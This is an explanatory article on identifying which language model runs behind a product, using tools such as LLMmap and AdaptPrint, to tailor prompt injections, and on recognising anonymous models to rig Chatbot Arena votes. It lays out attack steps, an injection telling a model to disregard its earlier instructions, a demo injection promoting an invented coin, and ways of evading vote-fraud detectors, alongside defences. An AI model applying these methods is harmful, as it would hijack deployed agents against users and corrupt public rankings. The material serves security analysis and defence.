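# Identifying the AI model behind a product in order to manipulate it

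## What an attacker gains by knowing the model

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a vast amount of text, that writes replies to the text it receives. A few companies make the most capable ones. Many other businesses rent or download these models to build products such as customer-service chats, shopping assistants and systems that sort job applications. Often the business does not name the model it uses, but an outsider can sometimes work it out from how the product behaves. Different models are vulnerable to different tricks, so knowing which model a product uses may help someone manipulate the product.

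### A hotel listing and its reader

Suppose a travel website offers an assistant that finds and books hotel rooms. The assistant is a *deployment*, a product or service in which a language model runs behind an interface, with its instructions, settings and tools. The website's owner writes the *system prompt*, hidden instructions that the model receives before anything the customer types. Because the model opens listings, compares prices and pays, it is an *agent*, a language model that acts through tools to carry out a task. The *harness* is the software that supplies the model's tools and carries out its actions. Two travel sites can run the same model in different harnesses, and a site can swap its model without changing anything the customer sees.

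The owner of a mediocre hotel wants more bookings. The owner can't change the system prompt or the harness, but does write the hotel's listing, which the model reads. The owner could plant text in the listing that gets the model to follow the owner's instructions instead of the customer's, which is called a *prompt injection*. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 technical post from the US standards agency, attributes this weakness to the way agents combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside material into a single input for the model.

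The owner could also exploit the model's preferences without tampering with its instructions. If the assistant ranks hotels by their descriptions, it is an *LLM judge*, a language model used to score, rank or select texts, people or products. Judges may show *self-preference*, a tendency to rate text written by the same model above equally good text from other sources. If this one does, the owner could improve the hotel's ranking by having the same model write its description.

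Neither trick works every time. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. If 30 of every 100 assistants that read a listing book it, the rate is 30%. A *tailored attack* is an input designed for one known model, and *transfer* is when that input also succeeds against a different model.

To tailor the listing, the owner has to find out which model reads it. Inferring this from the model's behaviour is called *fingerprinting*. It is active if the observer chooses the inputs, for instance by putting questions to the travel assistant, and passive if the observer only watches, for instance by recording how a visiting agent clicks and scrolls on the hotel's website. In *closed-set identification*, the observer's classifier picks from a fixed list of models. *Open-set identification* must also handle models outside that list, since new ones appear all the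 time.

### The steps of the attack

In the full attack, the attacker identifies the model, studies it outside the product, designs an input that works there, and then uses that input on the product.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) argue in *LLMmap* that identifying a product's model is worth the trouble because the attacker can then develop an attack against that model elsewhere. Their tool identifies a chatbot's model from a few of its answers. If the model is open, the attacker downloads a copy and runs search methods that use the model's internal workings to find text that steers it. If the model is proprietary, the attacker opens an account with the vendor and looks for such text by trial and error there. Either way, the product receives only the first few questions and the finished attack. Trial and error on the product itself would take far more queries, which its operator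 might cap or notice.

Pasquini and colleagues also simulated all four steps on their own machines. Their target was HuggingChat, an open-source chat program with web search, running Microsoft's small open model Phi-3-mini. They asked it eight questions, and their tool ranked the correct version first. They then used a copy of the model to generate a string of text tuned to it, and put the string in a web page on a subject the victim would look up, along with an instruction to promote an invented cryptocurrency. When the chat program retrieved the page, it promoted the coin. This single demonstration on one small model shows that the steps can work together, but it doesn't show how much identifying the model contributed, because they did not run an untailored injection for comparison.

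An attacker who knows which model a product uses may be able to skip most of the work of developing an attack. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) studies how websites can recognise the model behind a visiting browser agent. It points out that an attacker who knows the model can consult existing collections of inputs known to break it, or start an automated search with far fewer possibilities to try.

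People who break into ordinary computers have for decades started with reconnaissance, which normally includes learning which operating system a machine runs. The network scanner Nmap has detected operating systems since 1998 by sending probes to a machine and comparing the replies with a large database. Nmap's manual chapter *Remote OS Detection* explains why this helps attackers. One reason is that it rules out weaknesses that do not apply. For example, a flaw in Solaris 7 to 9 is hard to test for remotely, but a machine running Solaris 10 does not have it. Another is that attack code often has to match the system exactly, and the attacker may get only one try because the wrong code crashes the service. Defenders use the same scan to find machines they still need to patch. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, now lists the equivalent step for AI systems. Its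 entry *Discover AI Model Family* says that an adversary may find the model named in documentation or infer it from responses, and can then tailor the attack.

Attackers already try to identify models on a large scale, though apparently for a different purpose. The security firm GreyNoise runs decoy servers that record who scans the internet. Its *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes 80,469 sessions in eleven days from 28 December 2025, in which two internet addresses tried more than 73 model endpoints with harmless questions, probably to see which model answered. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* reports that decoys running from February to June 2026 received about 31,000 requests for a server's list of available models, but only 446 that asked a model to identify itself. The targets in both cases were exposed servers, many of which return the model's name on request. GreyNoise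 judged that its visitors were looking for unprotected access to paid models, and neither set of records shows anyone trying to sway a hotel booking or a hiring decision.

An input that manipulates a language model works at different rates on different models, so the benefit of knowing the model is a difference in average success rates. The comparison with operating systems fails on this point, because a given version of Solaris either has a flaw or does not.

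### Putting a number on it

Let *p*(*m*) be the probability that the product runs model *m*, and let *s*(*a*, *m*) be the rate at which input *a* succeeds on model *m*. An attacker who knows the model uses the best input for it. An attacker who does not must settle on one input and accept its average success over all the models that might be there. The value of knowing the model, *V*, is the gap between the two:

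*V* = Σₘ *p*(*m*) · maxₐ *s*(*a*, *m*) − maxₐ Σₘ *p*(*m*) · *s*(*a*, *m*)

It is never negative, since an informed attacker can always fall back on the input that a blind one would have used.

Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of perfect information. Security theorists arrive at it by studying how systems leak secrets. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) defines a secret's vulnerability as the expected gain from the adversary's best action. One measure of a system's leakage is how much that gain rises, on average, once the adversary has seen the system's output. Here the secret is the model's identity, and the output is whatever the fingerprinter observes. *Self-Defense* (2024), which applies the theory to working out which website a person is visiting, points out that an adversary may guess a password because the user chose a weak one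 or because the system leaked it. Likewise, an attack on a product may succeed because the model is vulnerable to almost any attack or because the product revealed which model it uses, and hiding the model's identity helps only in the second case.

The numbers in the following example are invented. There are two models and three inputs.

| Input | Success on model 1 | Success on model 2 | Average if the models are equally common | Average if model 1 has 90% of the market |
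|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| B | 5% | 40% | 22.5% | 8.5% |
| C | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Best input for the known model | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Suppose attack A succeeds 40% of the time against model 1 and 5% of the time against model 2, and attack B does the reverse. If the models are equally common, an attacker who doesn't know which one a product uses succeeds 22.5% of the time with either attack. Knowing the model raises this to 40%, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. If model 1 has 90% of the market, the uninformed attacker picks A and succeeds 36.5% of the time, so knowing the model adds 3.5 points.

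Real fingerprinting makes mistakes. Suppose it identifies the right model 95% of the time, whichever model is running. The attacker then uses the right input in 95% of cases and the wrong one in 5%, and succeeds at a rate of 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 5% = 38.25% in both markets. The errors lower the success rate by less than two points, but in the lopsided market 38.25% is only 1.75 points better than guessing. If the fingerprinter were right less than 90% of the time in that market, the attacker would do better by ignoring it and assuming model 1.

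Identification is therefore worth little where one model dominates, because guessing works. This is one form of *model monoculture*, in which many decisions rest on one model or on models that fail on the same inputs. In the second form, *V* is also small, because the same input works on every model. If input C's success rate rises to 30% on both models, the value of identifying the model in the equal market drops from 17.5 points to 10. At 40%, the value is zero. In either case, a low *V* does not mean the deployer is safe, because the attacker can do nearly as well without fingerprinting. A deployer might respond with a *panel* of several models that decide together by vote, average or veto. An input may then have to sway more than one model at once, and identifying one member of the panel is no longer enough to choose the input.

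### Using the name and fitting the input

The simplest way for an attacker to use a model's name is to address the model by it. *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for testing agents, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o with injected messages that addressed the model neutrally, by its correct name or by a rival's name. The attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases with the neutral wording, 44.8% with the correct name and 23.7% with the rival's name. On the one model tested, knowing the name therefore gained the attacker nothing over neutral wording, while a wrong guess roughly halved the success rate.

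Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, repeated the test on banking tasks and got 12.69% with the neutral version, 14.25% with the right model name and 11.1% with a wrong one. Their main experiment had 64 combinations of task and injection. If they used the same 64 here, the 1.56-point gap between the neutral version and the right name is a difference of one combination.

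Fitting the whole input to the model helps an attacker far more. The NIST staff, working with the UK's AI Security Institute, developed new injections against a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known ones well. On tasks they had held back from development, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings that the team had not designed them for. This matters for the four-step attack because an attacker with a copy of the model does not usually have a copy of the product.

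The newest figures, from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), are even larger. The team collected injections from live websites and replayed them against seven browser agents, where they succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. A program then rewrote each failed injection based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in all. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, to 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and to between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five.

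Neither jump measures the value of identification, because both compare an old input with a new one that took a great deal of work. The formula compares the new input with the best one that the same work could have produced without knowing the model, and neither study included one. Chen and colleagues also count a task as broken if any of the 64 attempts succeeds, a more generous standard than the success rate of a single input. On 27.73% of the tasks, their program eventually succeeded against all seven agents, though with a separately adapted injection for each.

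The formula assumes a single try, but the number of tries also affects success. When NIST staff repeated five attacks 25 times each, average success rose from 57% to 80%. An attacker who can keep trying has less need to know the model. In the invented example with equally common models, an attacker with ten independent tries who uses A five times and B five times succeeds at least once 94% of the time. Using the right input all ten times raises that to 99%, so the gap shrinks from 17.5 points to about 5. Repeated tries don't help a job applicant who may submit only one résumé.

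## LLMmap: naming a chatbot's model from eight answers

LLMmap, named after Nmap, is the tool that Pasquini and colleagues used on HuggingChat and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. It sends a chatbot eight questions and classifies the answers. In their tests, it identified the right version out of 42 about 95% of the time. Other teams have since measured lower accuracy for LLMmap on newer models with longer system prompts, and higher accuracy with different methods.

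### Why asking for the name fails

Pasquini and colleagues found that the simplest approach, asking the chatbot what it is, is unreliable. The method resembles banner grabbing, in which network engineers connect to a server and read the name and version it sends back. Most of the language models tested could not give their own name. Those that could usually gave only the family, such as Llama or Phi, without the size or version. Only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version. A deployer can also override the answer by putting a different name in the system prompt.

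Many models give a wrong name even when nobody has told them to. The LLMmap paper lists 14 examples. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B called itself GPT-3, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named Google's DeepMind. The usual cause is training data. Developers often train a model on text written by another company's model, typically one of OpenAI's, and the new model learns to give the other's name.

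Newer models still misname themselves. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a 2026 survey on the forum LessWrong, asked 190 models short identity questions in eight languages, without a system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only about 8% of all answers contained one, and for the median model the share was below 1%. Much of the error came from a few models and languages. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 models gave a wrong name, it was nearly always Claude. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong name only in Chinese. An earlier and smaller survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, found that 36 of 102 models named a different model at least once.

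An attacker would do worse than the 8% suggests, because the larger survey checked only the family name and used models with no system prompt. *Invisible Traces* (Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025) simulated products with system prompts. It used one model to generate questions for the product until a second model rated a reply informative enough. This method identified the right model 31.6% of the time but never identified a Qwen model.

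A wrong name can still help identify a model if the model gives it consistently. When asked about their identity, Phi-3-mini answered GPT-4 and the medium-sized Phi-3 models correctly answered Phi, so the question distinguishes them. LLMmap therefore includes two questions about identity, and its classifier treats the replies like any other text.

### Choosing the questions

The attacker sees only the chatbot's answers, which depend on both the model and the deployer's choices: the system prompt, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and perhaps a procedure such as looking up documents before answering. Pasquini and colleagues call these choices the prompting configuration. A useful question gets answers that differ between models but stay similar when only the configuration changes.

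In symbols, let *A*(*q*; *v*, *s*) be the answer to question *q* from model version *v* in configuration *s*, and let *d* measure how much two answers differ. The attacker wants a question for which

*d*(*A*(*q*; *v*, *s*), *A*(*q*; *v*′, *s*)) is large on average over pairs of versions *v* and *v*′, and

*d*(*A*(*q*; *v*, *s*), *A*(*q*; *v*, *s*′)) is small on average over pairs of configurations *s* and *s*′.

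Most questions are poor for identifying a model, either because the same model's answers vary too much or because different models' answers are too similar. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) gives an example of each. When asked for a romantic poem, every model writes a different one, but the same model also writes a different one on a second try. A simple factual question gets a stable answer, but nearly the same one from every model.

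The LLMmap team used the two requirements as a guide rather than computing them. They wrote some questions by hand and had ChatGPT produce similar ones, for a pool of about 50. Some ask how the model was made, such as how much data it was trained on. Models tend to invent the answer, and their inventions differ from model to model. The pool also contains requests that a model should refuse, because refusals have characteristic wording that a system prompt rarely changes. Questions on controversial subjects work for a similar reason, since training has usually given the model a careful standard reply. Malformed questions, such as ones that mix languages, show how the model handles unusual input.

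System prompts interfere most with the identity questions, so LLMmap wraps these in a prompt injection that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The injection raised accuracy by 4% on one question but made little difference to the requests that models refuse, which were already stable.

A search program then built the final set one question at a time. At each step it tried adding each remaining question in turn, trained a classifier on each enlarged set, and kept the question that raised accuracy most. Accuracy levelled off after eight questions. A question that performs poorly alone can still be chosen if it separates a few models that the other questions fail to distinguish.

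### Turning eight answers into a name

Nmap can look up a machine's replies in a database because the same operating system sends the same replies. A language model may word its answer differently every time, so LLMmap needs a classifier that has learned which differences distinguish one model from another.

The classifier starts from an existing text-embedding model, which turns text into a list of 1,024 numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. LLMmap converts each question and its answer, joins the two lists, and compresses the result to 384 numbers. A small neural network then combines the eight results into one list of 384 numbers that describes the whole exchange. The trained part of the program is about 30 megabytes and runs on an ordinary computer. Because the classifier takes the questions as input too, the attacker can also rephrase them.

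In the closed-set version, a final layer converts the list into a choice among the 42 known models. Adding another model means retraining.

The open-set version has no such layer and uses the list itself as the model's signature. It trains on pairs of exchanges, learning to produce similar signatures when both come from the same model, even under different system prompts, and dissimilar ones when they come from different models. To add a new model, the attacker asks it the eight questions in several configurations and stores the average signature. To identify an unknown chatbot, the program computes its signature and returns the model whose stored signature is closest, measured by the angle between the two lists. Users could share a growing database of signatures, as Nmap's users do, without retraining anything.

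### How often it was right

The 42 versions were 36 open models popular on the sharing site Hugging Face and six proprietary ones, three each from OpenAI and Anthropic. All date from 2024 or earlier. Pasquini and colleagues simulated chatbots by combining these models with 60 system prompts, various randomness settings, and templates for two common procedures: answering from retrieved documents and reasoning step by step. Four in five of the simulated chatbots used neither procedure.

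Each model answered the questions in 75 configurations to produce the training data. The team reserved half of the system prompts and templates for testing, so that the classifier could not score well by recognising a system prompt from its training data.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose among 42 known models after three questions | 90% |
| Choose among 42 known models after eight questions | 95.3% |
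| Match a model to its stored signature | 91% |
| Match a model that was absent from training to its stored signature | 81% |
| Do the same for ten models added later | 82% |

Random guessing among 42 models would be right 2.4% of the time. The 81% figure is the most relevant to an attacker, who will usually face models newer than the classifier. In the invented market with two equally common models, that accuracy would still raise the attacker's success rate from 22.5% without identification to about 33%, compared with 40% with perfect identification.

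Of the ten models added later, five belonged to families that LLMmap had trained on and five did not, and LLMmap scored almost the same on both groups. The questions therefore seem to work on models that weren't used to choose them, though all ten were small open models.

All the figures in the table assume that the right model is in the database. When it isn't, the closest signature belongs to some other model. The team built a second classifier to detect this from statistics such as the average and spread of the distances to all the stored signatures. It was right about whether a model was in the database 82% of the time, in a test where guessing would give 50%. An attacker who relied on it would still get a fair number of confident wrong answers soon after a new model is released.

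Many of LLMmap's mistakes are between closely related models. Its lowest accuracy among the 42 models was about 85%, for Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Most of these errors confused it with Smaug, which Abacus.AI had made by fine-tuning the same model (training it further on new examples). Such a mistake may matter little to the attacker if the same inputs manipulate both models, but the LLMmap tests do not measure that.

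Fine-tuning moves a model's signature by different amounts depending on what it changes. Pasquini and colleagues compared five fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original. The closest was a version whose makers had removed its refusals, since it answered other questions much as before. The farthest was a version trained on medical material, which worded its refusals differently and named OpenAI as its creator, whereas the original correctly named Meta. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports a similar limit for newer techniques, which could distinguish increasingly similar models but had difficulty distinguishing closely related fine-tuned variants of the same model.

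The team used the open-set version for their HuggingChat demonstration, with a system prompt chosen at random from those they had set aside for testing. They did not try LLMmap on anyone else's product.

### Blocking the questions

An operator who knows LLMmap's questions could block them, but the attacker can reword them. Pasquini and colleagues tested a stronger defence that checks the chatbot's answers for model or vendor names and stock refusal phrases. If it finds either, it replaces the answer with a fixed sentence in one version and with a randomly chosen model's answer in another.

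Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The random model reduced it further than the fixed sentence did, because it misled the classifier instead of just depriving it of evidence. But the defence covers only answers to identity questions and requests for forbidden help. When the team replaced these with other kinds of questions, accuracy returned to roughly its old level.

They then tried questions that an operator could not ban without turning away normal customers. They drew three random sets of 30 requests from a public collection of everyday tasks, such as rewriting a sentence or finding synonyms. Each request revealed less about the model than one of LLMmap's own questions does, but with enough of them accuracy reached about 90%. To use this method, the attacker has to send more queries and train a new classifier. Rewriting every answer or imitating another model might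 be a better defense, but that is a separate problem.

LLMmap's eight original questions are easy to catch, even with filters designed for other purposes. Li and colleagues ran them through three kinds of checks that companies already put in front of chatbots. A prompt injection detector flagged three of the questions, and a detector of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety rules) flagged four. The third check rejects questions that don't fit the product's purpose. Across 18 simulated products, it rejected LLMmap's questions in 133 of 144 cases.

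### Longer system prompts

Li and colleagues also tested LLMmap on more realistic products. Most system prompts in the original tests were a few sentences long. Li and colleagues used eight short prompts and ten written in the style of real services, most of which were several times longer. They ran 12 models with these prompts, and LLMmap had to identify each model from a list of 27 candidates. The candidates included recent models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but none of the largest and most expensive ones.

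LLMmap named the right model in 36.6% of cases when its reference answers came from a single general system prompt. Accuracy rose to 57.4% when the references came from the other system prompts in the test and the list of candidates was limited to the 12 models actually in use. The first condition is harsh, since the original team trained LLMmap on 75 configurations of each model. Even so, the 95% accuracy clearly depends on training configurations that resemble the product's.

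Bhardwaj and Mishra found a smaller drop. They rebuilt the test with 60 system prompts of their own, and LLMmap reached 74.8% with eight questions. Their passive classifier, which reads only a product's answers to other people's ordinary prompts, reached 79.5% with eight answers. The two methods together reached 85.7%.

Li and colleagues propose AdaptPrint, which tries to work around the hidden system prompt by starting from the product's own writing. It first asks a question that suits the product, such as a comparison of goods for a shopping assistant. It then has each candidate model answer the same question and continue the product's answer from several points partway through, and asks both the candidates and the product a follow-up question. The program picks the candidate whose text most resembles the product's. A long passage of the product's writing limits how the text can continue,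 so the system prompt matters less. With three starting questions, AdaptPrint identified the right model in 80.6% of cases among 27 candidates and 87.0% among 12, at a cost of about four cents per product. The topic filter that stopped most of LLMmap's questions rejected only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54.

### Ordinary conversation and current models

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, identified models from short conversations about subjects such as customer support and negotiation, without special questions. A small language model played the other party, and a person reading the logs would see nothing odd. A simple classifier then examined which words and letter sequences the chatbot used, how often it used each punctuation mark, and how long its messages were. It picked the right model out of six in 98% of conversations. Between GPT-OSS-20B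 and GPT-OSS-120B, two sizes of one OpenAI model, it was right 95% of the time.

The 98% is not directly comparable with LLMmap's 95%. With six candidates, random guessing is right 17% of the time. White and colleagues also appear to have split their data for this test by conversation rather than by system prompt, so the classifier had probably seen each system prompt before. Their method needs about a thousand labelled conversations for every combination of model and system prompt, and they concede that nobody could collect these as fast as companies revise their prompts. The six models, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, were also small or old by the time the paper came out in 2026.

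Two good tests have been run on current models, both with the model inside an agent. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) used multiple-choice questions with no right answer, because models have surprisingly fixed preferences. When asked to choose a colour of the rainbow 20 times, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash chose red every time, while GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue. With ten such questions, the team identified 25 models from ten families with 99.0% accuracy. They also tested seven of the models inside four widely used agents, presenting the questions as a check required to use an online service. All the agents completed the check, and 30 answers identified the model 99.7% of the time.

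The other test is in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with LLMmap and is about identifying the models that attackers use. The researchers built decoy servers that require a visiting agent to name its model and write something, such as a record of a planned change, before it can get the passwords it is after. They identified the right one of 15 models about 90% of the time, using the declared name, or the writing when the name looked false. The accuracy held when the classifier had not seen the agent's harness or its type of task.

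The names the agents gave followed the same pattern as in the surveys. In 32% of runs the agent gave at least one false name, usually that of a retired model, and 13 of the 15 models at some point called themselves an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When *Say Shibboleth* told agents to give a fake name, the names became useless for identifying the model, but the agents' writing still helped.

These results show that current models remain easy to tell apart if the observer can choose the prompts and the list of candidates is fairly short. Identification is harder with longer lists. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) collected one-word answers to trivial requests, such as naming a random number, from 165 models. Comparing the answers identified a model's family correctly 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Checking a single claim about a model's identity worked better. At the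 threshold where the test was as likely to reject a true claim as to accept a false one, each error rate was 7.3%. However, Bruckner could write the system prompt, which an outsider questioning a finished product cannot do.

### What the laboratory set-ups leave out

These tests assume that one model produces all the answers. Bhardwaj and Mishra point out that a customer-support chatbot may send simple questions to a small, cheap model and difficult ones to a larger one. If a product chose between two models at random for each question, LLMmap's eight questions would all reach the same model less than 1% of the time. The rest of the time, the classifier would receive a mixture of both models' answers, unlike anything in its training.

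Routing by difficulty could mislead the attacker more. The eight questions are short, so they might all go to the smaller model, which LLMmap would correctly identify. But if the larger model handles the task the attacker wants to influence, the attacker will prepare an input for the wrong model. Questions on the product's own subject carry less of this risk. Li and colleagues expect a product that routes by subject to send both of their related questions to the same model, although they did not test this.

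A product may also have a second model edit the first one's output, or remove stray phrases and reformat the text before the user sees it. Either step removes some of the patterns that identify a model. The operator may also replace the model between the questions and the attack.

The same model can behave differently depending on who runs it. Bruckner compared pairs of companies offering nominally the same model, and in 10 of 34 pairs their answers differed as much as those of two different models. Some hosts may run a compressed version to save money, or another model entirely. An attacker who records a model's signature at one host may therefore fail to recognise it at another.

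Many products also give the observer much less to read than a chatbot does. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* found that accuracy drops sharply on tasks such as rewriting, where the model has little freedom in its wording. A system that only ranks hotels or scores job applications reveals even less, and a rejected applicant may never see any text the model wrote.

There is very little evidence from real products, because their operators seldom reveal which model they use. White and colleagues held 250 conversations with the customer-service assistants of five airlines, but could not check which model any of them used, so they tested whether a classifier could tell if two conversations came from the same assistant. They first removed the airlines' names, disguised the travel details and dropped the first message. The classifier still scored a same-assistant pair above a different-assistant pair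 about 87% of the time, and about 93% when it pooled 50 samples. The assistants have recognisable styles, but these may come from their system prompts as much as from their models.

Li and colleagues tested their method, AdaptPrint, on a live product whose model was public, a Python-programming chatbot on the website Poe. AdaptPrint correctly identified the model as GPT-4o mini after two questions.

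## Leaderboard votes: recognising anonymous models in order to rig a ranking

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names and records the vote. Companies often use the ranking to show off their models, according to The Decoder.

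According to LMArena's FAQ, visitors can chat with a model they choose by name, but they can vote only when the models are anonymous. A voter who can recognise an unnamed model from its answer gets around this rule, and can favour that model however badly it answers. Recognising the model is enough to manipulate the ranking, because the ranking comes from people's votes and the attacker can vote, whereas an attacker who has identified the model behind a travel assistant still has to find an input that works on it.

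### From votes to a ranking

The Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their games. If models *i* and *j* have ratings *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the probability that a voter prefers *i* is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of their contests, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%. The site finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, then sorts the models by rating.

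Very few votes can separate neighbouring models in the ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can change the order of the top models. The ratings also depend on one another. If model X starts winning more, earlier victories over X count for more, so the models that beat it rise a little too.

### Recognising the answers

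Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, studied the attack with members of the Arena's team. Their attacker only has to tell one target model from all the others, can choose the request, and can buy sample answers from most of the candidates. This is easier than LLMmap's task, which was to identify one of 42 models behind an unknown system prompt.

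Asking a model to identify itself worked for some models but not others. Gemini 1.5 Flash never gave a recognisable name in response to any of five wordings of the question. The Arena also discards votes when an answer contains a model's name, so the team tried to identify models from their answers to ordinary requests. For each request, they collected 50 answers from the target model and 50 from a mixture of other models, then trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared. On English requests, the classifier was right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models they report in detail, against 50% for guessing. Using only the length of the answer gave an accuracy of 63% to 78%. With the most revealing kinds of request, such as mathematics problems or questions in other languages, accuracy passed 95% for most of the 22 models tested.

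These tests used equal numbers of answers from the target and from other models, but the target seldom appears on the Arena. With 129 models paired at random, each model would appear in 15 or 16 of every 1,000 contests. A classifier that mislabels 5% of answers would catch nearly all of those, but it would also wrongly detect the target in almost 100 of the remaining contests. An attacker could avoid some of these errors by voting only when the classifier's confidence is very high.

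### How many votes it takes

Huang and colleagues then simulated the attack on a copy of the Arena's records, which held about 1.7 million votes. They assumed 95% accuracy and an attacker who votes only when they recognise the target. The table lists the votes cast separately from the contests the attacker must go through to encounter the target often enough.

| Model and starting place | Change | Votes | Contests |
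|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | Up to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | Up to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st | Down to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Llama-13B, 129th | Up to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| Llama-13B, 129th | Up to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The effort needed to change a model's rank depends on the gap to the next model and on how many votes the models already have. It took 3,125 hostile votes to move one version of GPT-4o, in third place with 77,509 votes, down a single place. Llama-13B had only 2,443 votes and was much easier to move.

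The vote counts are probably too low. They come to about 15 votes per 1,000 contests, which is roughly how often the target really appears, so they seem to leave out votes cast when the attacker mistakes another model for the target. Those votes would go to many different models and largely cancel out, but the attacker would cast several times as many votes as the table shows, giving the operator more chance to notice.

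### Voting when the target is absent

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears makes no use of about 99% of contests. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the other contests as well. Because all the ratings are connected, a vote between two other models can help the target. The clearest case is when the model ranked just above the target appears, and the attacker votes for its opponent. In other contests, a program calculates which result would help the target most.

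In a simulation where the attacker knew every model's name, this method raised the target by an average of five places in 5,000 contests. Voting only for the target and abstaining otherwise took 20,000 contests to do the same. Min and colleagues count every contest as a vote, including those where the attacker abstains, so their headline figure of "hundreds" of votes is hard to compare with Huang and colleagues' figures.

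The method requires the attacker to recognise every model, which is harder than recognising one. Min and colleagues trained a classifier on 25 models, and it identified the right one about 79% of the time on new requests. It also correctly identified the model behind 328 of 360 answers they collected from three models on the real Arena. In a smaller simulation with this classifier, the target models rose by about five places on average if the attacker had the full voting records, and by about three with only the published ratings. If the attacker voted only for the target and recognised it perfectly, the target rose by about two places.

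*InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) repeated the comparison with votes released in July 2025. The attacker voted for the target and against the three models that started at the top. Moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth to first this way took 22,200 contests, compared with 45,800 when the attacker voted only for o3. But the attacker cast 3,066 votes instead of 1,618, which left more for the operator to examine.

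Cho and Kim also built a better detector by training a language model to tell the target's answers from close imitations. Shown one answer from the target and one from another model, it picked the right one in 91% of cases for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using word counts, the figures were 71%, 85% and 89%. Taking o3 to first place required 22,200 contests with either method, but for a model that started in 45th place, the better detector cut the number from 85,200 to 64,700. Beyond a certain accuracy, choosing which contests to vote in matters more than small gains in recognising the models.

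*Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) reports that image generators can also be recognised from their output, so image leaderboards have the same weakness.

### What the defences would cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues estimate the price of an attack by adding three costs:

cost = (number of accounts × price of an account) + (number of contests × price of a contest) + cost of the detector

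If the Arena had no defences, an attacker would need only one account and would pay almost nothing for contests. The main expense would be the detector, which cost at most $440 in the paper's set-up, or about $2.20 for each of 200 requests. The Arena has always had some defences, so a real attack would have cost more.

Requiring voters to log in makes rigging more expensive, because each account needs an email address, a social media profile or a phone number. Limiting the number of contests per account raises the cost further, because attackers need more accounts. If each account could enter 100 contests, moving a model from fifth place to first in the table would take 2,060 accounts. Huang and colleagues do not estimate what an account costs, but at a hypothetical price of $1 each, the total would be only $2,060. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, adds a small cost per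 contest, since attackers can pay services to solve it.

In theory, the defence that would cost an attacker the most is to ignore votes on requests that someone has used before. If the attacker had to train a new detector for every contest, at $2.20 each, the same climb would cost about $453,000 and moving up a single place $39,600. But these figures assume that a detector works for only one request. Min and colleagues, and Cho and Kim, built classifiers that also work on new requests, so an attacker could train one and keep using it.

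The operator can also look for suspicious voters. One test calculates how likely an ordinary visitor would be to cast the same votes as a given user, and flags the user if that probability is unusually low. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but failed against those who consulted the public ranking and voted for the higher model, as most people would. To catch the second group, the Arena could publish slightly false ratings and look for voters who follow them, but larger distortions would make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

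Min and colleagues got similar results. Suspending users who repeated the same action 100 times in a row cut the gain of an attacker who nearly always abstained by 80%. The test for improbable votes detected one of their two more advanced attack methods until the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal. The detection rate then fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. The other method was hard to detect even without normal-looking votes.

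They also tried deleting any vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning, based on past results. The target still rose six or seven places, instead of about ten. This filter also deletes some honest votes, because a weaker model sometimes gives the better answer.

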